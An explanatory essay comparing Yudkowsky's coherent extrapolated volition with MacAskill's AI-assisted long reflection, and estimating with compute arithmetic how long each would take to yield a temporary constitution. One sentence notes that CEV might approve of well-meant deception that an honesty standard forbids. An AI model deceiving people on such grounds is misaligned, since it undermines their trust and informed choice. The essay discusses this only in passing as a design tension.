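# Computing humanity's values or deliberating with AI help: which is faster, and should speed decide?

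## Two ways to arrive at values for an AI to act on

Anyone who builds an AI system to make important decisions for people has to settle what the system should aim at. The designers could write the aims down themselves, have the system satisfy whatever people ask for now, or have it act on the values people would hold if they had learned more and thought for longer. There are two broad ways to find out what those values are. On the computed route, a computer predicts them, starting from what people are like today and working out how their wishes would change with specified improvements in knowledge, thinking and character. Such a prediction is called an extrapolation. On the deliberative route, real people do the learning, arguing and deciding, with help from AI systems. The best-known computed proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky put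 forward in 2004. The best-known deliberative proposal is the long reflection, which the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill described in interviews in 2018.

### Why present wishes are a poor guide

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces the idea with the example of Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his decision, and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wanted box B all along. Fred would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was, and he will predictably regret choosing box A when he opens it.

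The extrapolation in this case is so short that people make it without noticing. Yudkowsky then describes a case that needs a much longer one, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and is asked what code he would want an AI to run. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, along with views on moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. The code he wrote would depend on how those years went, and today's Fred might not recognise himself in the man who wrote it. Some of his present wishes are still relevant, even to things he has never seen. He would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips, for example.

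People's wishes can be morally wrong as well as uninformed. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018), MacAskill asks what would have happened if people had faced the same design problem a few hundred years ago, when "what do we want?" meant in practice what white men wanted. An AI that did what that society wanted would have supported slavery. Long and serious thought doesn't always reveal such mistakes. In a passage quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill points out that Aristotle was brilliant and morally committed and still defended slavery. If people today are making mistakes that serious, an AI that locks in their present wishes will lock in the mistakes too. Inferring people's wishes from their behaviour instead of asking them doesn't solve this problem. MacAskill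 imagines a man who robs a shop every morning to buy heroin, and a sensible friend wouldn't conclude that buying him heroin would help him.

Yudkowsky does not want people to treat one another this way. He thinks a human helper should go only as far as the friend would readily agree to, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering in others' lives to help them. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. Yudkowsky makes an exception for a machine as powerful as a genie, because it could kill Fred by simply obeying a dangerous wish.

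### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's definition, which he calls poetic, has eight clauses, four of which describe changes to the people whose wishes count. CEV is what they would wish if they "knew more", as in the diamond example. They would also have "thought faster", which he extends to thinking better. For example, someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, after another week on the problem, see and prefer a simpler way. They would also be more the people they wished they were. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Fred, who now plans to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts others, but a look inside his mind shows that he hates Steve and is rationalising. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that will grow stronger over the years. If he hated less, he would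 be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Finally, people would have "grown up farther together". A person who made every decision alone in a padded cell would become someone real life would never have produced, so the computation has to model how people influence each other. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can predict this exactly, but he thinks it is no harder in principle than predicting one person.

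Two more clauses determine which of the resulting wishes the AI should act on. The first is that the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges". Where humanity's course depends on decisions it has not made yet, the AI should leave the options open and wait. The second is that different people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere", which depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people share them. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong and clear preference among 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak and muddled one among 60 percent. Ruling something out takes less agreement than bringing it about. A wish counts for less the more unpredictable and self-contradictory it is, and the harder it would be to explain to the person today. If the extrapolation as a whole is too chaotic, a young AI of this kind leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or shuts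 itself down.

The remaining clauses apply the procedure to itself. People may have desires they would rather not have counted, so the computation should extrapolate only the parts of them that they want extrapolated. It should also be able to rewrite or replace itself if the extrapolated people want that.

Because of this last provision, "one-shot" describes CEV only loosely. Yudkowsky offered CEV as an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for extrapolating volition, whose purpose is "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want". Its output might be a better method of extrapolation, a constitution or a legislative procedure, rather than a fixed answer that an AI carries out for ever. It might also produce nothing, because the system shuts down in an orderly way if the extrapolated wish is that no machine should act on extrapolated wishes. While writing the proposal, Yudkowsky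 decided that his rules about how much agreement an action needs might not belong in the first procedure, because a rule that demands compromise is almost impossible to remove by compromise.

This affects any estimate of how long the computed route would take. The programmers need not get the first procedure exactly right, but it has to be good enough to answer extremely complex questions, and Yudkowsky imagines them tinkering with it for years. He also allows that different reasonable starting procedures may lead to different stable results. If the output is a legislative procedure, people may then have to use it, so the deliberative route would start only after the computation had finished.

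### The long reflection and viatopia

One of the early statements MichaelA collected, from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, describes a period of "perhaps tens of thousands of years" in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value, perhaps with improved mental abilities, before it takes an irreversible step such as spreading to the stars. MacAskill puts two stages before this period, in which humanity first reduces the risk of extinction to roughly zero and then builds a society that is good at reflecting and keeps as many options open as it can.

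AI has a large part in his version. He told the Future of Life Institute that AI systems would do moral philosophy, give people arguments and perhaps create new experiences that inform their moral views. People would keep the judgement about right and wrong, or hand it to the machines gradually over a very long time. He rejects telling obedient AIs to figure out what is right and then do it, which he calls "quite a reckless thing to do". Asked about CEV in the same interview, he said he did not know much about it but had always found it under-defined. He said his own preferences were incomplete and probably contradictory, and he could not see what idealising them would mean until somebody spelled out how to do it. He also thought it very unlikely that the world would choose his own proposal.

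MacAskill has since come to treat the long reflection as one proposal for what a broader idea, viatopia, would look like. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, he defines viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". He compares aiming for it to adventurers lost in the wilderness making for higher ground when they may not know where they ought to end up. Under his stricter definition, a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning an outcome at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. His provisional list of what would help a society qualify includes very low catastrophic risk, the ability to coordinate, and people who are able and motivated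 to reflect on their values. He deliberately leaves duration out of the definition because he thinks it unwise to assume that such a state must last a long time.

### The ground between them

CEV and unaided human reflection are two ends of a range. A proposal's place in that range depends on who does the thinking and how much of it people work through themselves.

| Set-up | Who does the thinking | What passes through human heads |
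|---|---|---|
| People reflect without AI | People | Everything |
| AI systems supply arguments and people judge them | Both | The arguments and all the judgements |
| Two AI systems debate what a person should conclude | Mostly AI systems | One path through a large tree of arguments |
| A machine predicts what people would say after a week's thought, and they carry on from there | Mostly the machine | Each intermediate result |
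| Software emulations of human brains reflect | The emulations | Possibly some intermediate results |
| CEV | The machine | Nothing until there is a final result |

Whether a process resembles human thinking is a separate question from whether it happens in human heads. The emulations' thinking would resemble human thinking step for step, but it would happen outside any human head. With CEV, it is unclear whether the computation would resemble human thought at all or reach the same conclusions by other means.

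Proposals also differ in other ways that affect how long they take. The output may be an explicit statement of values that people can read and understand, or the values may be present only in how a system behaves. Some designs let a person review the result and veto it, and some plan several rounds, with a rough answer early and a careful one later. The need for speed also varies. If many AI systems are competing, whoever reflects has to produce at least provisional answers quickly to know which resources are worth having, whereas a single project with a secure lead can take longer. MacAskill's gradual transfer of judgement would move a society along the range between computation and deliberation over decades or centuries. "Computed" and "deliberative" are therefore best read as names for the two directions along that range, and most of what anyone is likely to build would have elements of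 both.

### From 10,000 years to months

The proposed durations for reflection have shrunk a great deal. In January 2018 MacAskill told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, to imagine perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. Later that year, he suggested "a period of a million years or something" to the Future of Life Institute. Will Aldred's *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024) mentions private discussions in which people took seriously a reflection of "just weeks". Aldred adds that calendar time is probably the wrong measure if a great many very fast AI systems do most of the work. In his viatopia essay for Forethought, MacAskill writes that with so much machine thinking available the process "might not need to last very long in calendar time". Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* allows for either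 thousands of years, if human decision-makers insist on going through the whole process themselves and will not defer to AI advisers, or possibly "just months".

Stefan Torges of Forethought (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, compares several of these figures and attributes the change to assumptions about how much of the work AI would do. He doubts the argument that if AI compresses a century of intellectual progress into a decade, it will compress reflection too. He thinks AI can speed up the discovery of facts far more than it can speed up changes in what a person values. In his view, an estimate of "months" requires handing almost all of the reflection to AI systems.

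Much of the shrinkage disappears if the early numbers are read another way. MacAskill may have been saying how much time a reflection would be worth, rather than predicting how long it would take. His words mostly support this reading. He told Wiblin and Harris that for a species that may last billions of years, "a mere 10,000 is actually absolutely nothing". In the longer extracts in MichaelA, he says that a person should spend at least a few minutes thinking about which career to choose, and that the equivalent for a civilisation is tens of thousands of years. Ten thousand years is 0.001 percent of a billion years, and even a million years is only 0.1 percent. When the Future of Life Institute's interviewer raised the drawbacks of delay, MacAskill answered in these terms, and said his aim was a position in which people "can take as long as we need".

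The figures fit the passages better as a budget for how much deliberation to allow than as a forecast of how long it will take. Still, 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years does sound like a literal description of the process, and the Global Priorities Institute included the length in its description. If the figures are a budget, "10,000 years" and "months" are not estimates of the same quantity, because a reflection could easily contain 10,000 years' worth of deliberation and finish within months.

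The short estimates are also weakly supported. Torges bases his impression that people in the field think in weeks or months on Aldred's footnote, which reports conversations that outsiders cannot check. *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* treats "months" as a possibility that depends on how far people are willing to defer. None of these writers estimates the time by dividing the work into stages and asking how long each would take. They also hardly discuss how long it would take to predict the same conclusions by computation and persuade anyone to accept them. Suppose both routes had to reach the same result. Which would get there first, by how much, and should the difference decide which one humanity takes?

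## Fix a common finish line

We can compare the speed of the two routes only if both must produce the same thing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a computation could list a few urgent safety measures within two years, and that a worldwide deliberation could agree on a constitution within ten. The computation looks five times faster, but its task is smaller, and a deliberation might have agreed on the safety measures in six months. This mistake is easy to make with the existing proposals, because the long reflection aims at an account of what is ultimately valuable, while CEV at first aims only at a better procedure.

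The two results also have to be equally reliable and equally easy to undo. A text that people can amend next year takes less work than the same text in a form that nobody can ever change. Four finish lines cover most of what people have in mind:

1. A few emergency measures that nearly everyone would endorse, such as stopping an AI from killing everybody.
2. A temporary constitution, meaning rules about who decides what, which people can revise.
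3. A settled ranking of ways to use the long-term future. People could still reopen it if somebody found a new argument.
4. A final specification that an AI carries out irreversibly.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky's three measures of how far to trust an extrapolated wish help explain why a ranking is much harder to compute than an emergency measure. Two of them are spread and muddle. Spread is unpredictability. If you have a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can know or calculate today, your volition about the banana has spread. Muddle is self-contradiction. Someone has a muddled volition if he would not want a banana if he got one, but would complain indignantly if he didn't get one.

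Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now. At short distance they would readily agree. At medium distance they would need a long education before the wish seemed obvious, and at long distance they would find it incomprehensible. In Yudkowsky's example of a very distant wish, there is an 80 percent probability that our unimaginably remote future selves value cheesecake enormously, for a reason nobody today can understand.

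Yudkowsky thinks this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. In general, he lets spread, muddle and distance weaken "do this" much faster than they weaken "stop", because "do this" closes off more of the future. If there are a thousand equally likely futures, a warning against one leaves 999 open, so little is lost if the warning is wrong, whereas an instruction to bring one about closes the other 999. This only justifies narrow prohibitions. Forbidding every future except one amounts to commanding that one, so Yudkowsky wants more agreement behind a prohibition the more futures it rules out.

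### What each finish line demands

Emergency measures mostly involve stopping something. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want a CEV to satisfice, accepting a good enough answer instead of searching for the best one. It would give civilisation "emergency first aid" and leave humanity to do its own work and decide its own future. He thought this might need only coarse modelling. The computer would predict the wishes of the population as a whole and choose a measure that was acceptable across the range of likely predictions. In his example, an approximate extrapolation gives 99 percent confidence that a perfect one would show between 78 and 82 percent of people agreeing on some proposition.

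Predicting a whole population removes a lot of error, but only some kinds. If each of 8 billion people independently had an 80 percent chance of agreeing, the share who agreed would almost always fall within about a thousandth of a percentage point of 80. A two-point margin of error would therefore come almost entirely from mistakes that affect many people's predictions at once, such as misjudging how people respond to a certain kind of argument, and adding more people doesn't cancel those. Yudkowsky worried that such mistakes could arise if programmers rule out simulations detailed enough to be conscious, because the coarser models may be systematically biased. Coarse modelling is safest where the predicted majority is so large that even a big shared error would not overturn it.

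People's wishes hardly need extrapolating on questions like that, because people can already say that they don't want an AI to kill them. A deliberation mainly has to establish that the danger is real and that the measure would work. Yudkowsky himself later decided that CEV should wait until after the emergency. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of his proposal, recommends that the first advanced AI be a limited system that carries out specific tasks and gets humanity out of immediate danger, with CEV as a possible target for the second. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also avoids extrapolation by proposing a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules. These help with almost any goal, and developers can already check accuracy and competence against outside facts. The standard could conflict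 with CEV, which might approve of some well-meant deception that the standard forbids.

For a temporary constitution, a computation has to predict which procedures people would accept for settling their disagreements, but not how they would settle them. Yudkowsky thought an estimate like "78 to 82 percent" might be enough. Keeping the constitution temporary may be harder. He guesses that the successor to the initial dynamic would contain a bill of rights, perhaps one that binds every later system even if people change their minds. A clause like that is a final specification, even if the rest of the constitution can be changed. The choice of who gets a say can also be irreversible. In Yudkowsky's view, a collective procedure can decide to give each person a separate wish, but a system that starts with separate wishes has no way to rewrite the rules between them.

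People who deliberate about a constitution have to agree on procedures while they still disagree about goals. In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) thinks committing now to one vision of the future would be a great mistake. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, from the same series, recommends making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary. MacAskill has since proposed holding a convention during a one-month pause in AI development.

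A first draft can be written quickly. Anthropic (2023) asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, from which the company produced 75 principles. Most statements had broad support, although the voting software identified two opinion groups. But participants cast an average of only 34 votes each, and the rules were for a chatbot, so the exercise is weak evidence of how long it would take to reach considered agreement on a constitution for humanity. Drafts also need revising. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, calls the document Anthropic later wrote for its Claude models "at best a second draft" and thinks it is far too early to make it difficult to amend.

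A settled ranking needs "do this" wishes extrapolated far from people's present views, which Yudkowsky trusts least. Coarse modelling would no longer be enough, because a small shared error could reverse a close comparison. Deliberation would have to settle questions on which those affected cannot object. People who will never exist cannot complain about being left out, and designers could build digital minds that never protest against servitude.

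A final specification needs all of this, plus assurance that no later discovery would give people reason to regret it. The computation would have to predict that regret, and the deliberators would have to be willing to bind everyone who comes after them. Even a veto from the Last Judge, the inspector Yudkowsky proposed, would be too late once the AI had started.

### Reflection may not converge

A ranking can serve as a finish line only if people would eventually agree on one. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), another of Forethought's *Better Futures* essays, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that they would. People today agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but these are useful for almost any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they prefer both want diseases cured. If they had the technology to pursue their ideals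 to the limit, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss in which people have hardly any preferences left, and the second could see that as a disaster.

Humanity has also done very little moral reflection so far, and people's views could move much further apart as they do more. Two people who leave the same spot will be close together after ten metres, whichever way they walk, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill picture reflection as at least partly a random walk. In a pure random walk, the typical gap between two walkers grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart. Arguments that pulled everyone in the same direction would counteract this. How far apart people end up depends mainly on how many such arguments ethics contains, which nobody knows.

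AI advice should remove many disagreements that rest on factual mistakes or plain errors of reasoning. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that each person will be able to run billions of simulated reflections, each covering millions of years. They still don't expect agreement, because people would have different starting points and choose different ways of reflecting. Some would refuse to let the process question their religion, for example, and many would ignore conclusions they disliked. An argument that would persuade someone after a million years of reflection may not persuade them today because its conclusion is, in Yudkowsky's terms, too distant, just as one couldn't explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

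They think the problem arises whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't want to act on them. If there aren't, different people's idealised selves might not agree. Even two convinced classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. They would also need the same method of idealisation, including how much weight to give intuitions and how far to depart from their present views.

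Failure to converge would be a problem for both methods, though it might show up sooner in the computation. If CEV found no coherent wishes, it would fail visibly, and Yudkowsky insists that the programmers must not force an answer out of it. People who are still deliberating get no such signal and could go on for centuries without knowing whether they were close to agreement.

He does expect some agreement, because better information would remove some disputes and, he argues, hatreds cancel out while goodwill towards everyone adds up. People need not agree on everything. In Arbital's example, CEV would protect people from an AI that would turn them into paperclips, but it would not interfere with their pizza toppings. If people's wishes did not cohere on anything, he would suspect a bad definition of volition and try a few others. Needing a dozen attempts would be a bad sign, because the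 definition that finally passed would probably just be the first one whose flaws were hidden.

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade. If most people wanted a fairly conventional utopia and a minority were total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing in the universe as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies. Each side would get nearly everything it wanted without agreeing on a ranking. Trade works less well between groups that want the same resources for incompatible purposes, and threats could ruin it. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat them to extort resources from someone who cares about them. After working through these arguments, MacAskill raised his personal estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from less than 1 percent of what it might be to between 5 and 10 percent,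 so he still thinks a good bargain is far from assured. *Positive Alignment* (2026) drops the common endpoint and aims to support many people's different and changing goals.

### Thinking may have no natural end

Kaarel Hänni's objection applies even if everyone agrees. In *An Advent of Thought* (2025), a series of notes, he argues that thinking is an infinite endeavour, with more always left to do than has been done so far. One note, *thinking (ever better) will continue*, considers a history in which people largely solve ethics through 100,000 years of careful reflection and then put the results into practice. Hänni calls this "profoundly weird". He argues that there will always be more to work out about how to think better, and he expects advanced minds to spend most of their time thinking because they enjoy it. He concedes that a catastrophe could stop it and that progress may slow after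 an early burst, but he suspects the end is more than 10 billion years away at the 2024 rate of thinking.

The objection is most damaging to a final specification. Hänni argues in *alignment is infinite* that no fixed protocol could deal with ways of thinking its designers had never encountered, just as it is hard to imagine anyone in 1900 foreseeing the internet and working out how to manage it. Hänni accepts that smaller problems are finite, including how to end the current period of high risk from AI. The objection therefore does not rule out emergency measures.

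A ranking might survive it too, if the unanswered questions matter less and less. A LessWrong comment on *An Advent of Thought* describes a game with infinitely many puzzles, all equally novel. The first is worth half a point, the second a quarter, and so on, so a player who has solved *N* puzzles has 1 − 1/2<sup>*N*</sup> points. Solving ten puzzles earns 99.9 percent of the available score, with infinitely many still unsolved. If ethics were like this, people could stop at a good enough ranking. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think the last few disagreements could decide most of the future's value, which is a reason to doubt that ethics is like this.

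In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes replies that a finite learning method can handle an unlimited subject without being the best possible method. His example is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games by playing against itself. Ideal settings might have halved the 40 million games it needed, but it still played far better than any human. Another commenter answers that efficiency isn't the problem, because a chimpanzee would never think of general relativity however much evidence it saw. A temporary constitution works in either case as long as people can replace the method as well as its conclusions.

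The constitution is the most useful finish line for timing both routes because emergency measures may need neither route, people may never agree on a complete ranking, and no known test could confirm that a specification should be final.

| Finish line | Evidence needed from a computation | Evidence needed from a deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency measures | Predicted support too large for a plausible shared error to overturn | Support across opposed groups once they know the facts |
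| Temporary constitution | Different models predict that people would accept the same procedures, and every clause can be repealed | Acceptance by people who disagree about ends, and amendments that work in practice |
| Settled ranking | The same order from different starting procedures and from longer extrapolations | The same order from groups that reflected separately, and no change with more time |
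| Final specification | Proof that no later way of thinking would overturn it | The same proof, and consent to bind all later generations |

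## Time the computation: is an extrapolation quicker than the reflection it models?

To produce a temporary constitution by computation, somebody must specify what to calculate, collect data about people, and then run the calculation. Faster chips directly shorten only the last step. The time needed for the specification depends on how quickly the designers can settle what they mean by an improved version of a person, and the time needed to collect the data depends on access to the people whose values count.

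### Specifying the calculation

Yudkowsky's remark about years of tinkering with the initial dynamic dates from 2004, and AI systems would now do much of the programming. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about once a month, according to *Data Insights* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. This spending reflects how much they use the agents but doesn't measure how much time they save. Coding may also be a small part of the job, because the programmers have to turn phrases such as "knew more" into a question with a factual answer, which a capable enough system can then estimate as it would any other fact.

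Some of the phrases are hard to define without circularity. You can't define wisdom as whatever you would call wisdom if you were wiser, because you would already need a definition to know what "wiser" means. Yudkowsky's solution is to compute the definition in rounds. The first round works out how a person would define wisdom if they knew more and thought faster. The next works out how a version of that person who is wiser by that definition would define it, and the process repeats until the answer stabilizes. Infants pose another difficulty. A six-month-old's mind doesn't yet contain the values of the future adult, so a literal extrapolation might produce a brilliant infant instead of a grown person. The programmers have to decide whether the extrapolation should include growing up in the ordinary human way.

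Testing could take longer than either of these. Programmers could have an extrapolation predict what volunteers will think after a week of reading and discussion, then wait a week to check. A prediction about a year of reflection takes a year to test, and if it fails, the corrected version takes another year. Testing a fifty-year prediction this way would require waiting for the reflection that the computation was supposed to replace. To avoid that wait, the programmers would have to trust that a method that works over a week or a year also works over fifty years.

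### Collecting the data

Yudkowsky leaves open whether the computation would have a complete readout of each person's brain or only an approximate model of their mind. No existing scanner can produce anything close to such a readout of a living person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scanner could do it in an hour. A million scanners working day and night would need eleven months to scan 8 billion people, and manufacturing them would probably take longer than that. A hundred scanners could scan a sample of 10,000 people in about four days.

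Cruder data would be quicker to collect. AI interviewers could talk to 10,000 volunteers in parallel, and Yudkowsky thought that even very rough modelling "from a tiny information base" might predict some aspects of what humanity would want. Researchers study separately how well AI systems predict people from data like these.

*25 Min Talk on Metaethical AI with Questions from Stuart* presents a design for deriving values from a model of the brain. In the discussion, one commenter objects that people's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings, especially the status games they are caught up in. If that is right, two people with similar brains could reach opposite conclusions because they had different friends, so even a perfect brain scan might leave out something important. The data and the simulation would have to cover relationships and institutions as well as individuals.

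### Running every step

Yudkowsky describes the ideal that the computation approximates. Someone would add new knowledge to your mind, have you think for a year, and see what your opinion was after fifty years of growing up. The most direct way to do this is to simulate all fifty years.

A simulated life has to happen in order, because Tuesday's thoughts depend on Monday's. Extra computers can add more people to the simulation, but they can't run its days in parallel. The shortest possible running time is therefore the number of simulated years divided by how many times faster than real life a simulated mind can run. Fifty years at 1,000 times normal speed takes about 18 days.

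| Simulated time | At 100 times normal speed | At 1,000 times | At 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 6 months | 18 days | 26 minutes |
| 10,000 years | 100 years | 10 years | 3.7 days |
| 1 million years | 10,000 years | 1,000 years | 1 year |

These speeds are illustrative, since nobody has simulated a whole human mind at any speed. Working in rounds also takes longer, because each round needs the result of the one before. Five rounds of fifty years at 1,000 times normal speed would take three months.

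The other constraint is the number of chips. Estimates of how much computation one mind needs usually start from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He considered four methods and gave most weight to working out how much computation it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform the same tasks. He concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second is more likely than not enough. He found anything from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> plausible, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed.

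Fifty years is about 1.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, one person's fifty years would take 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. For 10,000 people the total is 1.6 × 10<sup>28</sup>, about thirty times Epoch AI's estimate of the operations used to train xAI's Grok 4. For 8 billion people it is 1.3 × 10<sup>34</sup>.

Epoch AI counts the world's AI chips in "H100-equivalents", after a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. An H100 can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, or about twice that at the low numerical precision Epoch AI uses in *AI Chip Sales* to define the unit. On the lower figure, one H100 performs as many operations per second as one brain. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew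 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity has since been growing about 2.6-fold a year. At that rate the total would be around 50 million by the end of 2026, enough to simulate 50 million people at normal speed.

The table compares that whole stock with the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates at 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

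| Simulation | Operations | On all the world's AI chips | On OpenAI's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people for 50 years | 1.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 3.7 days | 3.5 months |
| 10,000 people for 10,000 years | 3.2 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 2 years | 57 years |
| 8 billion people for 50 years | 1.3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 8,000 years | 230,000 years |
| 8 billion people for 10,000 years | 2.5 × 10<sup>36</sup> | 1.6 million years | 46 million years |

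If the simulation includes everyone, the computation is far slower than the reflection it models. There are 160 people for every chip, so simulated humanity would live at 1/160 of normal speed, and fifty years of reflection would take 8,000 years to compute. Within Carlsmith's range, the run could take anywhere from 80 years, at 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second, to 800,000 years, at 10<sup>17</sup>.

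More and faster chips would help. If the world's computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, and the simulation used all of it, adding new chips as they arrived, the 8-billion-person run would finish in a little over nine years. But capacity would have to grow more than 7,000-fold in that time. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is still growing about 2.5-fold a year, but that this is already slower than in 2023.

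All these running times are also optimistic in other ways. They assume that chips always run at their peak rate, which real chips don't. Carlsmith's figure is for performing tasks as well as a brain does, given software that may be very hard to write, and copying a particular person's development might take much more processing power. Memory could also run out before processing power does. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all its connections. Izhikevich didn't have that much, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing that much data for a single brain would take 125,000 of them. The 3.7-day figure also requires programmers to spread each brain over 5,000 chips and run it 5,000 times faster than life.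 If they can't get beyond 1,000 times, the run takes 18 days however many chips they have.

### Can a sample stand in for humanity?

An extrapolation is most likely to be quick if it simulates a sample of people instead of everyone. If 80 percent of humanity would accept some constitution after reflection, a random sample of 10,000 would usually give a result within 0.8 percentage points of the true figure. This is well within the two-point margin that Yudkowsky thought might be enough.

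Sampling works much better for opinions that people already have than for opinions they would form together. CEV depends on what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", but a sample of 10,000 people is only the size of a small town. They would have no foreign countries and few specialists, and many of them would have lost everyone they knew. A group that makes up one in a million of the world's population, about 8,000 people, would have only a 1 percent chance of being represented, although its best argument might have changed everyone else's mind. A simulation could fill in the missing billions with crude models, but these would respond to arguments however the programmers assumed people do.

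One run isn't enough either, because it can't show where humanity's course is unpredictable and the AI should therefore leave options open. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a future that occurs in 1 percent of runs, you need about 300 runs. Even a hundred runs of the 10,000-person simulation would take a year on all the world's AI chips.

### Skipping steps

Predicting the result of reflection without simulating the thoughts that lead to it would take less computation. Astronomers can calculate where a planet will be in a thousand years without following its path day by day. Similarly, an AI that understood people well enough might go straight from what somebody believes now to what they would believe after fifty years of reflection. It might also need very few chips. Carlsmith points out that the most efficient way to perform a task need not resemble how the brain does it.

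Yudkowsky gives a reason to think this could work for populations. Many of the fine details of individual minds may only make the result less predictable, or affect wishes that other people don't share and that therefore drop out. If so, the computation can ignore those details. Cheap models may soon be plentiful enough to give many people an approximate stand-in. Elliot Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports Epoch AI's upper estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. That is about one for every four people, although an agent that can do office work isn't necessarily a good model of any particular person.

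Predicting fifty years of reflection in one step is hard to learn, because nobody has examples of people who reflected for that long with vastly more knowledge than anyone has today. Shorter steps are easier to check, but their errors accumulate. If an AI had a 99 percent chance of correctly predicting each year's change of mind and never recovered from a mistake, it would have a 61 percent chance of still being right after fifty years and practically none after a thousand.

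Chaos makes this worse because small initial differences grow exponentially, so better data help little. If errors in a model of someone's life doubled every month (an invented rate), data a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about ten months, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Yudkowsky thinks it is impossible to predict that you will walk into a barbershop in Spokane in five years. He adds that no amount of computing power could simulate a person perfectly, because quantum events would make the copy diverge from the original.

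But chaos is a problem for deliberation too. If real people reflected for fifty years, which of many possible courses they took would depend on luck, and they would never see the others. A computation could in principle compare many courses and identify the conclusions common to nearly all of them. Meteorologists can't say whether it will rain on a particular day next July, but they know July will be warmer than January. Similarly, a forecast of which constitution people would accept could be reliable even if nobody could predict who would propose it or which speech would be decisive. If the constitution itself depended on such accidents, the correct output would be that no single answer exists.

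A process can also lack shortcuts when nothing about it is uncertain. A process is computationally irreducible if no method of finding its result is faster than going through its steps. Cryptographers make puzzles that seem to have this property. The solver squares a number, divides by a fixed large number, then does the same to the remainder, perhaps a trillion times. As far as anyone knows, the solver can't skip ahead, and a million computers are no quicker than one. But the puzzle's maker knows which two prime numbers multiply to give the fixed number, and can use them to find the final remainder almost immediately.

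Nobody knows whether moral reflection is like this, or whether it has a hidden structure like that of the primes. Yudkowsky thinks that even for minds running on perfectly isolated hardware, there would be no way to extrapolate humanity perfectly "in advance, before running the process". He hopes some abstract features of the outcome are predictable anyway. Irreducibility would rule out skipping steps, but a computer could still take the same steps faster than people do. Even if reflection turned out to be irreducible, fifty years of it at 1,000 times normal speed would still take 18 days, and the chips would cost the same.

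### Would a safe long reflection already contain the answer?

One argument against the long reflection is that anyone who could hold it safely would not need to. To keep the world stable for thousands of years, some system would have to stop the influences that spoil people's reflection, such as wars and mass manipulation, while letting through those that improve it, such as good arguments. Telling the two apart would already require knowing a great deal about how reflection ought to go. The system could use that knowledge to calculate the result, which would take much less time and cause much less suffering than living through the reflection.

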